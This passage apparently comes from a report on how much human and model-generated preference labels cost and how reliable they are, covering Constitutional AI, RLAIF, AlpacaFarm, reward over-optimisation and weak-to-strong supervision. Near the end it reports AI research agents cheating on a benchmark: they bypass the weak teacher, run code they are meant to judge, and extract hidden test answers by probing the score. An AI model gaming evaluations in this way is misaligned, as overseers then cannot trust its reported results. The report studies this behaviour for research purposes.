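Clients pay more for expert raters than the raters receive. Mercor says it pays experts over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and in June 2026 its revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion. If these figures cover the same work, clients pay roughly $1.37 for every dollar an expert receives, or about $152 for an hour of work at the average pay rate. At that price, 5,000 comparisons taking ten minutes each would cost around $127,000. At the attorney's rate of $400 an hour, the wages alone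 would be $333,000.

Academics sometimes find experts through personal contacts instead. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, recruited about 500 people on Prolific at roughly $12 an hour, and 465 remained after an attention check. It also looked for lawyers and judges among school alumni, 48 of whom completed the survey. That may be enough for one survey, but on-policy feedback requires experts who will return for every round of training.

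### Time limits, cancelled projects and the quality of judgements

High hourly pay does not guarantee careful work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, under the name Victoria, who joined a project for a leading AI developer. The client sharply cut the time allowed per task, and workers lost their pay for tasks that ran over. The workforce also tripled, so people refreshed their screens, unpaid, hoping to catch a task. Victoria's paid hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks combined. Another contractor had worked for two years on a project for the Russian company Yandex when the 30-person team learned by email that the project was over.

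In April 2026 Scale AI, another large labelling company, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time. Josh Dzieza, in an article for The Verge and New York Magazine quoted in Almost Social (2026), describes work arriving at short notice. On one project, he reports, new work arrived at seven in the evening. A worker asked how long it would last, to find out whether they could sleep. Nobody answered, and the group swapped tips for staying awake.

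These are individual complaints, and the reports do not measure how accurate the resulting labels were, but there are good reasons to expect that these conditions reduced accuracy. A rater who loses all pay for a task by running a minute over has a strong incentive to guess on hard cases, which are the reason for hiring an expert. Victoria also described marking guidelines that kept changing and team leaders who rarely answered questions, so two raters could disagree because they were following different versions of the rules. Skywork's labels were far more useful when annotators had guidelines and research tools.

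This kind of pressure also makes contractors more tempted to use a chatbot. Futurism reports that Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, and that a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal the company had caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs. When this happens, the client pays an expert's wage for a judgement it could have got from a model for almost nothing.

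## Constitutional AI and the replacement of human labels by model labels

A developer can also openly ask a model for its judgement, instead of paying a rater who secretly asks one. In December 2022 the AI company Anthropic showed that model judgements could replace much of the human labelling used to train a chatbot. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harmfulness. People wrote a short list of principles, which the researchers called a constitution, and a language model applied them.

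Constitutional AI was partly meant to make experiments quicker. When researchers change their minds about what an assistant should refuse, the old human comparisons no longer match what they want, and RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of new ones. With a constitution, researchers can edit a sentence and have the model label everything again.

### How Constitutional AI works

The process starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but that has had no training to refuse harmful requests. In the first stage, this model corrects its own answers:

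1. It answers a prompt meant to provoke something harmful. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app.
2. It criticises its answer according to one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Here it notes that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. It rewrites the answer, and now advises against the hacking.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made four revisions.

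A model without such training then learns to imitate the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The criticisms were often inaccurate, and large models did almost as well without them, but Bai and colleagues kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

The second stage works like RLHF, except that a model replaces the human raters on questions of harm. The assistant from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads both answers and a principle, then answers a multiple-choice question about which answer is better. One principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical and friendly person would be more likely to give. The label is the probability that the feedback model assigns to each option, such as 70% for the first answer and 30% for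 the second. These graded labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the preferred answer. The researchers fitted a reward model to the graded labels and to human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it to train the assistant.

| Input | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harm, used for labelling | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
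| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons to test the finished models | 18,409 | 0 |

Constitutional AI replaced human harmlessness labels with model-generated ones but kept human labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues expected that models could eventually supply the helpfulness labels too, but did not test this.

In the tests, crowdworkers chatted with two models and chose the better answer at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models hardly ever gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", a common fault of Anthropic's earlier assistant.

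Part of this advantage comes from a change in the instructions. The raters who supplied the older human labels had chosen the more harmless answer, and an evasive answer is harmless. In the new tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections. The testers penalised the older kind of model for behaviour that the earlier instructions had encouraged. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap. The experiment shows that a model with a few written principles can do better than an outdated set of human labels, but not that the model judges harm better than people do.

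Too much training on the AI labels made the assistant preachy, and it added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Having people redo all 182,831 comparisons would have cost about $122,000 at the 67 cents per comparison that Google researchers estimated the following year.

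### AI feedback at Anthropic and other developers since 2025

Anthropic has since changed the method considerably. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models and explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including conversations, answers that follow the constitution, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings serve the same purpose as the AI comparisons did in 2022.

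The new constitution gives reasons for the values it describes, because Anthropic came to think that a list of standalone principles would not prepare a model for unfamiliar situations. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) notes that the text runs to more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on drafts. The 2022 principles were short, and the researchers had chosen them ad hoc. Some of the human effort has thus moved from labelling examples to writing and arguing about a document.

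Anthropic still pays human raters in addition to using model labels. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety and capability report from July 2026, describes hiring workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It gives no label counts for this work, so it does not show what share of the preference data still comes from people.

Other developers combine human and model labels in different ways. In 2025, Skywork used language models to relabel millions of preference pairs after the models had learned from a much smaller number of human judgements. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes how AI feedback has spread from preference labels to evaluating finished models. Developers also use it during training to grade answers against lists of criteria, called rubrics, in subjects where no program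 can check the answer.

### Google's comparison of human and model labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs of answers, a comparison Bai and colleagues had not made. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Bai and colleagues' name for their second stage.

The three tasks were to summarise Reddit posts, give helpful replies and give harmless replies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already collected human comparisons for all three. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 language model relabelled the same pairs, and the smallest version was the policy being trained. For summaries and helpful replies, the labelling model wrote a short piece of reasoning before choosing. For harmless replies, it was given two labelled examples and chose without writing out its reasoning.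 The researchers showed the labelling model every pair in both orders and averaged the two results, because it tended to favour whichever answer came first.

The baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning, which for summaries was a model trained to imitate those written by Reddit users. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, and the RLHF summaries 73% of the time. For helpful replies, the rates were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared RLAIF with RLHF directly, they had no significant preference on either task. On the third task, they rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. The RLAIF and RLHF policies both wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and evaluators may favour longer summaries. Adjusting for length cut the win rates over the baseline to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for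 RLHF, which are still about equal.

The AI labels were nevertheless worse at predicting individual human choices. A reward model trained on human labels picked the summary that people preferred 79% of the time, while one trained on AI labels did so 74% of the time. The gap was wider for helpful replies, at 76% to 68%. Labels of unequal accuracy can apparently produce equally good policies, perhaps because the reward model only needs to push the policy in the right direction on average. A researcher who measures only how often a model's labels match people's may therefore misjudge how useful the model's labels are for training.

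Lee and colleagues report that their labelling model agreed with human choices on 78% of summary pairs, compared with 73–77% agreement among people. The comparison probably favours the model, because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater was very confident. The model agreed with people on about 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. The smallest PaLM 2 reached only 63% on summaries, and in 56% of pairs it chose the answer in the same position after the researchers swapped the two answers.

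The Google team also tried training without a reward model. A language model scored every new answer from 1 to 10 during training, so the feedback was always on-policy. No group of human raters could work fast enough to do this. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy trained with a reward model built from the same labeller's choices.

### The price of a human label and of a model label

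Lee and colleagues estimated that a model label costs less than a tenth as much as a human one. They based the human price on Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged between $90 and $129 for 1,000 units of 50 words, or about 11 cents per unit. A Reddit post with two summaries averaged 304 words:

**human label = 304 words × $0.11 / 50 words ≈ $0.67**

For the model price they used what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in 2023, which was $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. The labelling prompt averaged 830 tokens and the reasoning 61, and the model handled each pair twice, once in each order:

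**model label = 2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06**

Both figures are estimates rather than prices the team paid. The human labels came from existing datasets, and PaLM 2 did the model labelling, not GPT-4. The human figure is still plausible, since OpenAI's raters spent almost two minutes or more on each summary comparison, which comes to at least 62 cents at $20 an hour. The model figure may be too low for summaries, because the team's procedure has the model process the prompt twice, once to write its reasoning and again to choose. Charging for both passes would raise the price to about 11 cents. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training raters, hiring experts and setting up the model labelling.

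Sarr (2025), in *The Economics of Alignment*, treats the 67 cents as if it had been measured, calling it an empirical estimate and using it as the upper price of a human label. Sarr puts the cost of a model-made pair at 2.6 cents, but about half of that pays for training the model, not for producing the pairs.

Model prices have changed a good deal since 2023. The newsletter Natural20 lists Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those rates, the same label would cost 2.3 cents. But recent models often write much more than 61 tokens of reasoning. With 1,000 tokens for each order, the label would cost about 12 cents, twice the 2023 estimate, even though each token is cheaper.

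The price of a human label depends even more on the task. The expert judgement in the earlier cost example costs $18.33, more than 150 times the price of the 12-cent model label. Using model labels saves the most money on the hardest judgements, where researchers also have the most reason to doubt the model.

### Human and model labels for hate speech

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, April 2026) reports the prices actually paid for human and model labels. The researchers collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties to train small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants. Six people hired through Prolific labelled 5,000 comments for $416, including fees. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

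The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on each set of labels and tested them against the majority vote of several people. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, counts both missed cases and false alarms, and gives the rarer hostile comments as much weight as the others. With 3,800 labels from each source, the two sets of classifiers did about equally well. When trained on all the available GPT-5.2 training labels, three of the four classifiers beat their human-trained counterparts by 0.024 to 0.045. The best reached 0.771, against 0.726 with human labels. The fourth scored higher with human labels (0.740) than with GPT-5.2 labels (0.718).

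Hakimi and colleagues say the model labels cost roughly a tenth as much as the 3,800 human training labels, which they price at $316. They reached $316 by dividing the $416 evenly among the 5,000 comments. But 1,200 of those comments were for testing and received three or six judgements each, while each training comment received one. The training labels therefore account for 3,800 of the 8,150 judgements, or about $194, so the model labels cost about a seventh as much.

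A team that used GPT-5.2 to label the training set would still need the human-labeled test set, which cost $222 of the original $416. Its total cost would fall to about $250, a saving of 40%. The percentage saved would be greater in a larger project, since the test set does not have to grow with the training set.

### Where the human work goes

Model labelling still depends on people, but the price per label leaves out much of their work, such as writing instructions that produce the right labels. Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten people whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and the answers agreed little more than chance would predict. The researchers then split the question in two, asking raters whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

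GPT-5.2 needed the same change. It called 30% of the comments hostile when given a single question and 22% when given the two questions, which matched the share in the human test set. The team had discovered the problem through a pilot with people, and neither the $416 nor the $28 includes the cost of that pilot.

The labelling model's ability also comes from people. The feedback model in Constitutional AI was trained on a huge amount of human writing, and one variant, which reasoned before choosing, was also trained on human comparisons for helpfulness. GPT-5.2 was presumably trained on a great deal of paid human feedback, a one-time cost that OpenAI can spread over all its customers.

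Researchers have found evaluation the hardest step to hand over to models. Lee and colleagues had three people rate each of about 2,000 test cases. At 67 cents per rating, that would cost about $4,000, and probably more because raters read several answers at a time. Labelling the 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with a model. Human testing can therefore cost nearly as much as labelling when a model supplies the training labels.

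### Biases of labelling models and of human raters

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person would prefer an answer with the probability that a model would. Any difference between the two becomes part of what the policy learns. Suppose that people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, while the model prefers it 45% of the time. A sample of 100 human labels would typically miss the true figure by about five points. A million model labels would give almost exactly 45%, which is 15 points too low and would wrongly suggest that people usually prefer the longer answer. Researchers can correct such errors with a few human labels, but not by buying more model labels.

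Asking the same model repeatedly does not necessarily improve its labels either. Lee and colleagues had their labeller reason through each pair 16 times and averaged the results. Its agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the reasoning.

The hate-speech study found a bias of this kind in one topic, border control. GPT-5.2 labelled comments on it as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. Qwen3.5 and two other set-ups had the same bias, with gaps of 45 to 63 points. All of them apparently treated negative remarks about borders as hostility to immigrants, whatever the writer's position. Few comments were about border control, so the bias hardly changed the overall scores, and a team that looked only at those scores would have missed it.

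An expert who labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the earlier labels agreed with the human majority on 88% of them and with Qwen3.5 on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model labelled a comment hostile that the expert did not, sometimes because the comment criticised immigration policy without attacking immigrants. Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11–30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2–14% for those trained on human labels. Moderators who review only low-confidence cases would therefore catch fewer of the mistakes.

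*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that models often apply their own understanding of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and that they confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. This is a problem for any method based on written principles, because editing a principle may change the labels less than its author expects.

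A labelling model also cannot supply information it never learned. Its training data may cover what people have generally written about good medical advice, but not which of two new discharge letters one hospital's patients will misunderstand. The model can produce a plausible guess for every patient, but even a million guesses add no information about those patients beyond what the model already had.

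The usual reply to criticism of model labels is that human labels have similar faults. Anthropic's raters rewarded evasive answers. In the main round of the hate-speech study, one rater called 37% of comments hostile and another only 16%. The strictest rater differed most from the others on comments about welfare and economic competition, so the bias was specific to certain subjects. All six raters lived in Germany, and the researchers had not asked about their politics, so six other raters might have set a different threshold for hostility. Chehbouni and colleagues add that researchers have collected human evaluations for decades with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions, but they don't conclude that this makes models good enough. Researchers usually validate a model judge by its agreement with human labels, so poor human labels also weaken the case for the model.

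The reply is strong when model labels are compared with the common practice of buying one label per item from one crowdworker. In most cases, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels matched the majority of a human panel at least as well as single human labels did. The reply is weaker when the comparison is with a panel, because different people make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in a vote, and their disagreement is a sign that a case is difficult. The model repeated its mistake about border control throughout the topic, and a second model from another company made it too, so comparing the two would have given false reassurance. However, a panel does not protect against bad instructions, which push every rater in the same direction, as they did with Anthropic's evasive assistant.

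### Research questions that model labels can answer

Replacing human labels with model labels does little harm when the researcher decides what counts as a correct label, or when the conclusion does not depend on whether people would agree with the labels. For example, Bai and colleagues suggested labelling answers for dozens of traits, such as tone or caution, and studying how training on one affects the others. The labels for such a study only have to be consistent enough to teach each trait. With 24 traits and 50,000 comparisons each, they would cost about $800,000 at 67 cents per human label, or $27,000 at 2.3 cents per model label. Model labels also suit tests of whether a training algorithm can learn a given set of preferences.

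Model labels are also reasonable for training a classifier or an assistant if people test the result. Hakimi and colleagues found the bias about border control only because they had human labels to compare with. If GPT-5.2 had labelled the test comments too, its mistakes would have counted as correct answers, and the classifiers that copied them would have scored higher. Lee and colleagues used a language model to help choose which version of each policy to test, which may have favoured versions that models rate highly. But people made the final comparison, so the result is evidence about human preferences.

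Model labels cannot replace human labels when the research question is about people, such as whether users want an assistant to explain its refusals, whether raters notice a subtle error in a confident reply, or whether AI labels agree with human ones. A model can only predict the answers, and using its labels would assume that those predictions are right, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

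In experiments on oversight, an overseer closely related to the policy may share its blind spots. In one of Google's runs, the labeller and the initial policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy's replies to the original's 66% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can improve its helpfulness by its own standards. But if the model had a blind spot, the labeller would have had it too, and only the human evaluators could have noticed. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed.

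## Simulated raters and weak supervisors in research on training methods

Anthropic used model labels to train an assistant, so it wanted labels that would produce a good one. Other researchers use model labels to study training methods. When they compare two methods, they want each to succeed or fail as it would with human labels, so a simulated rater may need to copy people's mistakes as well as their preferences.

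The 2017 Atari oracle could look up the game's score. Conversations have no such score, so three designs from 2022 and 2023 each imitated a different part of what a person contributes. One used a group of prompted models, another a large reward model, and the third a small, error-prone language model.

### Simulated crowdworkers with added noise

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulated crowd for testing ways to learn from preference comparisons. They checked it against a real crowd of 16 Mechanical Turk workers, hired at a median of $21 an hour. Labels for 10,000 pairs of answers cost $3,000, and testing each model on 805 instructions cost another $242.

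The researchers simulated 13 raters by giving several OpenAI models different instructions and examples. When labelling training data, the software also reversed 25% of the choices at random. A thousand simulated labels cost $6 for training and $12 for testing, compared with $300 for a thousand human labels. A team that tested 50 versions of a method would pay about $12,100 for human testing and $480 for simulated testing.

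Without the random reversals, the simulated raters agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). The researchers mainly wanted to know whether using simulated raters would lead to the same choice of methods as using people. They ranked the methods twice, once with simulated raters supplying both the training labels and the evaluations, and once with people supplying both.

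The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order, but this included existing models such as GPT-4 that the team tested but did not train. Among the six systems the team trained, the correlation was 0.94, because two adjacent systems, both trained only on demonstrations, swapped places. The four methods that used preference labels came out in the same order both times. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a match would happen by chance once in 24 tries. The team also left two other methods out of the human tests because they had done badly during development, so it could not tell whether the simulator had wrongly rejected a method that works with people.

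The added noise was important. With human labels, Dubois and colleagues saw over-optimisation, the rise and then fall in quality that OpenAI had found when training summarisers against a fixed reward model. The noisy simulated crowd reproduced it, but labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not. A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that much longer optimisation was safe. They would also have ranked best-of-1,024 sampling, which generates 1,024 answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, far above reinforcement learning. With human labels, reinforcement learning did better.

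The single prompt's labels were too consistent, differing from the majority of three of its own labels only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy crowd. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which gives the policy more errors to exploit. Randomly reversing labels seemed enough on its own to bring back over-optimisation, although the effect was strongest when the team also used all 13 raters.

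Agreement with people is therefore a poor way to choose a simulator. One GPT-4 prompt reached 68%, more than the simulated crowd, but a single prompt could not reproduce the variation between raters. The more realistic labels also trained a worse model. The team used reinforcement learning with three sources of labels and asked people to compare the results with an older OpenAI model:

| Source of preference labels | How often people preferred the trained model |
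|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters with noise | 43% |

AlpacaFarm therefore saves researchers money while they look for a good method, but they still need other labels to train the final model. Its tests covered simple requests with a single reply, and every trained model started from the same version of LLaMA. The simulator also requires a model much stronger than the one under study, and the developer of the strongest model has no such model.

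### Over-optimisation measured against a gold reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure the exact shape of this rise and fall. They wrote that others had often observed the effect but had not measured it carefully because human labels were too expensive. Measuring how often people prefer a policy's answers takes about 2,500 comparisons for a standard error of one percentage point. A study of ten reward models at ten stages of optimisation would need 100 such measurements, or 250,000 comparisons, which would cost $167,500 at Google's estimate of 67 cents each. The 100,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used to train and check their reward models would add $67,000.

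"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" replaced paid human raters with a reward model whose scores it treated as correct. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, where it had been trained on human comparisons. It labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality.

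They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far each had moved the policy from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes answers from the new policy and averages the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to write them than the old one. For best-of-n it can be calculated directly:

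**KL = log n − (n − 1)/n**

With n = 1 the policy has not changed and the KL divergence is 0. With n = 1,000 it is about 5.9. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d, which is about 2.4 in that case. They found that these formulas fitted the gold score R, measured relative to the starting policy:

**Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)**

**Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)**

The researchers estimated α and β separately for each proxy and each optimisation method. In the best-of-n formula, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gains.

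Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2, so the best-of-n formula becomes R = d − 0.2d². Its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5, where the gold score peaks at 1.25. This corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gold score is back to zero, so the policy is no better than before optimisation, although its proxy score may still be rising. In general, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), so with half the β, the policy could move twice as far before the peak and gain twice as much.

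Larger proxies had smaller values of β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the value of on-policy feedback. If a team splits a total distance d into k rounds and fits a new reward model to fresh labels in each, the final gold score should rise by βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the experiment did not test either assumption.

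The gold model stands in for a human rater with fixed preferences who makes no mistakes. It leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what they actually want. A rater may prefer an answer that only appears to be correct, and if the gold model has learned the same preference, a policy that exploits it will count as a success. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their work. They add that the results might not transfer to human labels because reward models resemble one another, so a proxy may share more mistakes with the gold model than with people.

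Their results also complicate AlpacaFarm's finding about noise, because the policies over-optimised even though the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent. Noisy labels therefore cannot be the only cause of over-optimisation, but the noise in AlpacaFarm may have made the decline begin earlier, within the range that Dubois and colleagues tested.

### Larger gold models in 2026

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the number of labels affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M:

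**peak gain ≈ a + b√(log M)**

The gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If a is zero, as in their theoretical model, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only 40%. In that model, the policy can choose with any confidence only among answers that appeared in the comparisons, and the best of many random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. For example, the tallest person in a group of 10,000 is not much taller than the tallest in a group of 1,000.

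The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peaks. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slowdown. The pattern also held when the team added noise that reversed a third of the labels. But all the labels compared answers from the original policy, so the slowdown may not occur when teams collect new labels as the policy improves.

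Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an algorithm that collects comparisons of the current policy's answers and favours pairs its reward model is uncertain about. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a standard method that used 200,000 labels on the original policy's answers. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that was trained on real human feedback and was much larger than the policy. The simulator chose with some randomness, as people do, but it also judged the final policies, so no person took part in the comparison.

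At 67 cents a label, repeating this experiment with human raters would cost about $147,000, which Google could easily afford. Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels would eventually be as useful as a billion, but testing that projection with human raters would cost about $670 million.

### Small models as supervisors of larger ones

Simulated crowds and gold models represent raters who can judge the answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises, as people would be with a superhuman AI. The OpenAI team had no superhuman system to test, so it used a small model in place of the person and a larger one in place of the superhuman system:

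1. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers. This was the weak supervisor, and it still made many mistakes.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels.
3. A copy of the larger model trained on correct answers instead. Its accuracy, called the ceiling, showed what the student could have achieved with perfect supervision.

If the student only copies its supervisor, it will be no more accurate than the supervisor. But it may already have the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and the flawed labels may be enough to show it which task to do. The researchers measured this as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

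**PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)**

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, meaning the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. PGR is very sensitive to small errors when the supervisor and the ceiling are close. If they are three percentage points apart, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by about 0.33.

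Because no people are involved, researchers can repeat the experiment quickly with any pair of models. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and the results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
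| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Training the student on the text of the conversations first, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence reward encourages the student to keep its own answer when it disagrees with the supervisor. It worked very well on most of the language questions, but no technique worked on every task. The results were worst for predicting preferences, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF may work poorly for superhuman models without further advances.

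A weak model can stand in for a supervisor who lacks knowledge, but its mistakes may differ from a person's. The researchers worried most that human mistakes might be easier for the student model to copy. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so a future system may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes. Larger students in the experiment copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, but this trend might weaken or even reverse with human supervisors.

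Another difference is that GPT-4's training data probably included many examples of people doing these tasks well, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. Human writing would not contain examples of superhuman abilities. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this difference by testing an image model pretrained without labels, which still did much better than its weak supervisor. They also suggested checking the analogy by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models.

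*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives another reason to consider what kind of mistakes a supervisor makes. It asks how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. It explains that the two know different things, so the student can combine the teacher's knowledge with its own. How much a student could gain from a human teacher would then depend on how their knowledge overlaps, which cannot be measured from the accuracy of a small model standing in for the human.

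Some newer methods depend on the supervisor being a model. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a system that predicts which of the weak teacher's labels are correct and trains the student only on those. It bases the predictions on the teacher's internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. Researchers could not get these from a human teacher, though they might find a substitute, such as how long the person hesitates.

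### AI agents that run the experiments

An experiment that needs no human raters and is scored by a single number is also easy to hand over to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

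The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. The team also tried one of the agents' methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. That method had scored 0.78 on the original task, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better.

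The agents also found ways to cheat. Some noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so they ignored the weak teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Agents also worked out some hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so the 0.97 may be partly due to fitting the test. The results on new tasks are better evidence.

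The scores still depended on human judgement, since most of the chat data came from NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, for which people had already compared the answers. With these labels on a server, the agents could test hundreds of ideas without anyone paying for another comparison. The experiment therefore shows that agents can make rapid progress on a problem once the correct answers exist, but not how well the resulting methods would work with a human teacher.

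### What simulated raters leave out

None of these designs simulates the fatigue and delays that Kaufmann and colleagues warned about. AlpacaFarm simulates disagreement between raters and inconsistency in one person's answers, but it randomly flips each label with equal probability, while human errors often follow a pattern.

Suppose a rater who gets tired gives the wrong label 10% of the time in the first half of a job and 40% of the time in the second. The average error rate is 25%, the same as AlpacaFarm's noise. With on-policy feedback, the second half of the labels covers the newest version of the policy, so the reward model would get its least accurate labels for the outputs that matter most for the next stage of training. A simulator with evenly spread noise would not reveal this problem.

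Delay matters most for methods that learn continuously. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm can update after every 64 choices, and their simulator produces them instantly. If eight people each took two minutes per choice, each batch of 64 would take 16 minutes, and 20,000 choices would take about 83 hours of nonstop work.

### Repeating simulated experiments with people

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with people and with simulated users. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. One was a standard model, one had been trained on everyone's earlier ratings, one had also learned each person's preferences, and one received a description of the person in its prompt. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's profile.

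The simulated users predicted the group's ratings of the models very well. Model strengths estimated from simulated rankings had a correlation with those estimated from human rankings of 0.98 when GPT-4o held its own conversations and 0.99 when it read the human ones. In the second case, GPT-4o swapped the top two models, which people had found nearly equal.

It was much worse at predicting what an individual would choose:

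| Source of the prediction | How often it matched the person's favourite model |
|---|---|
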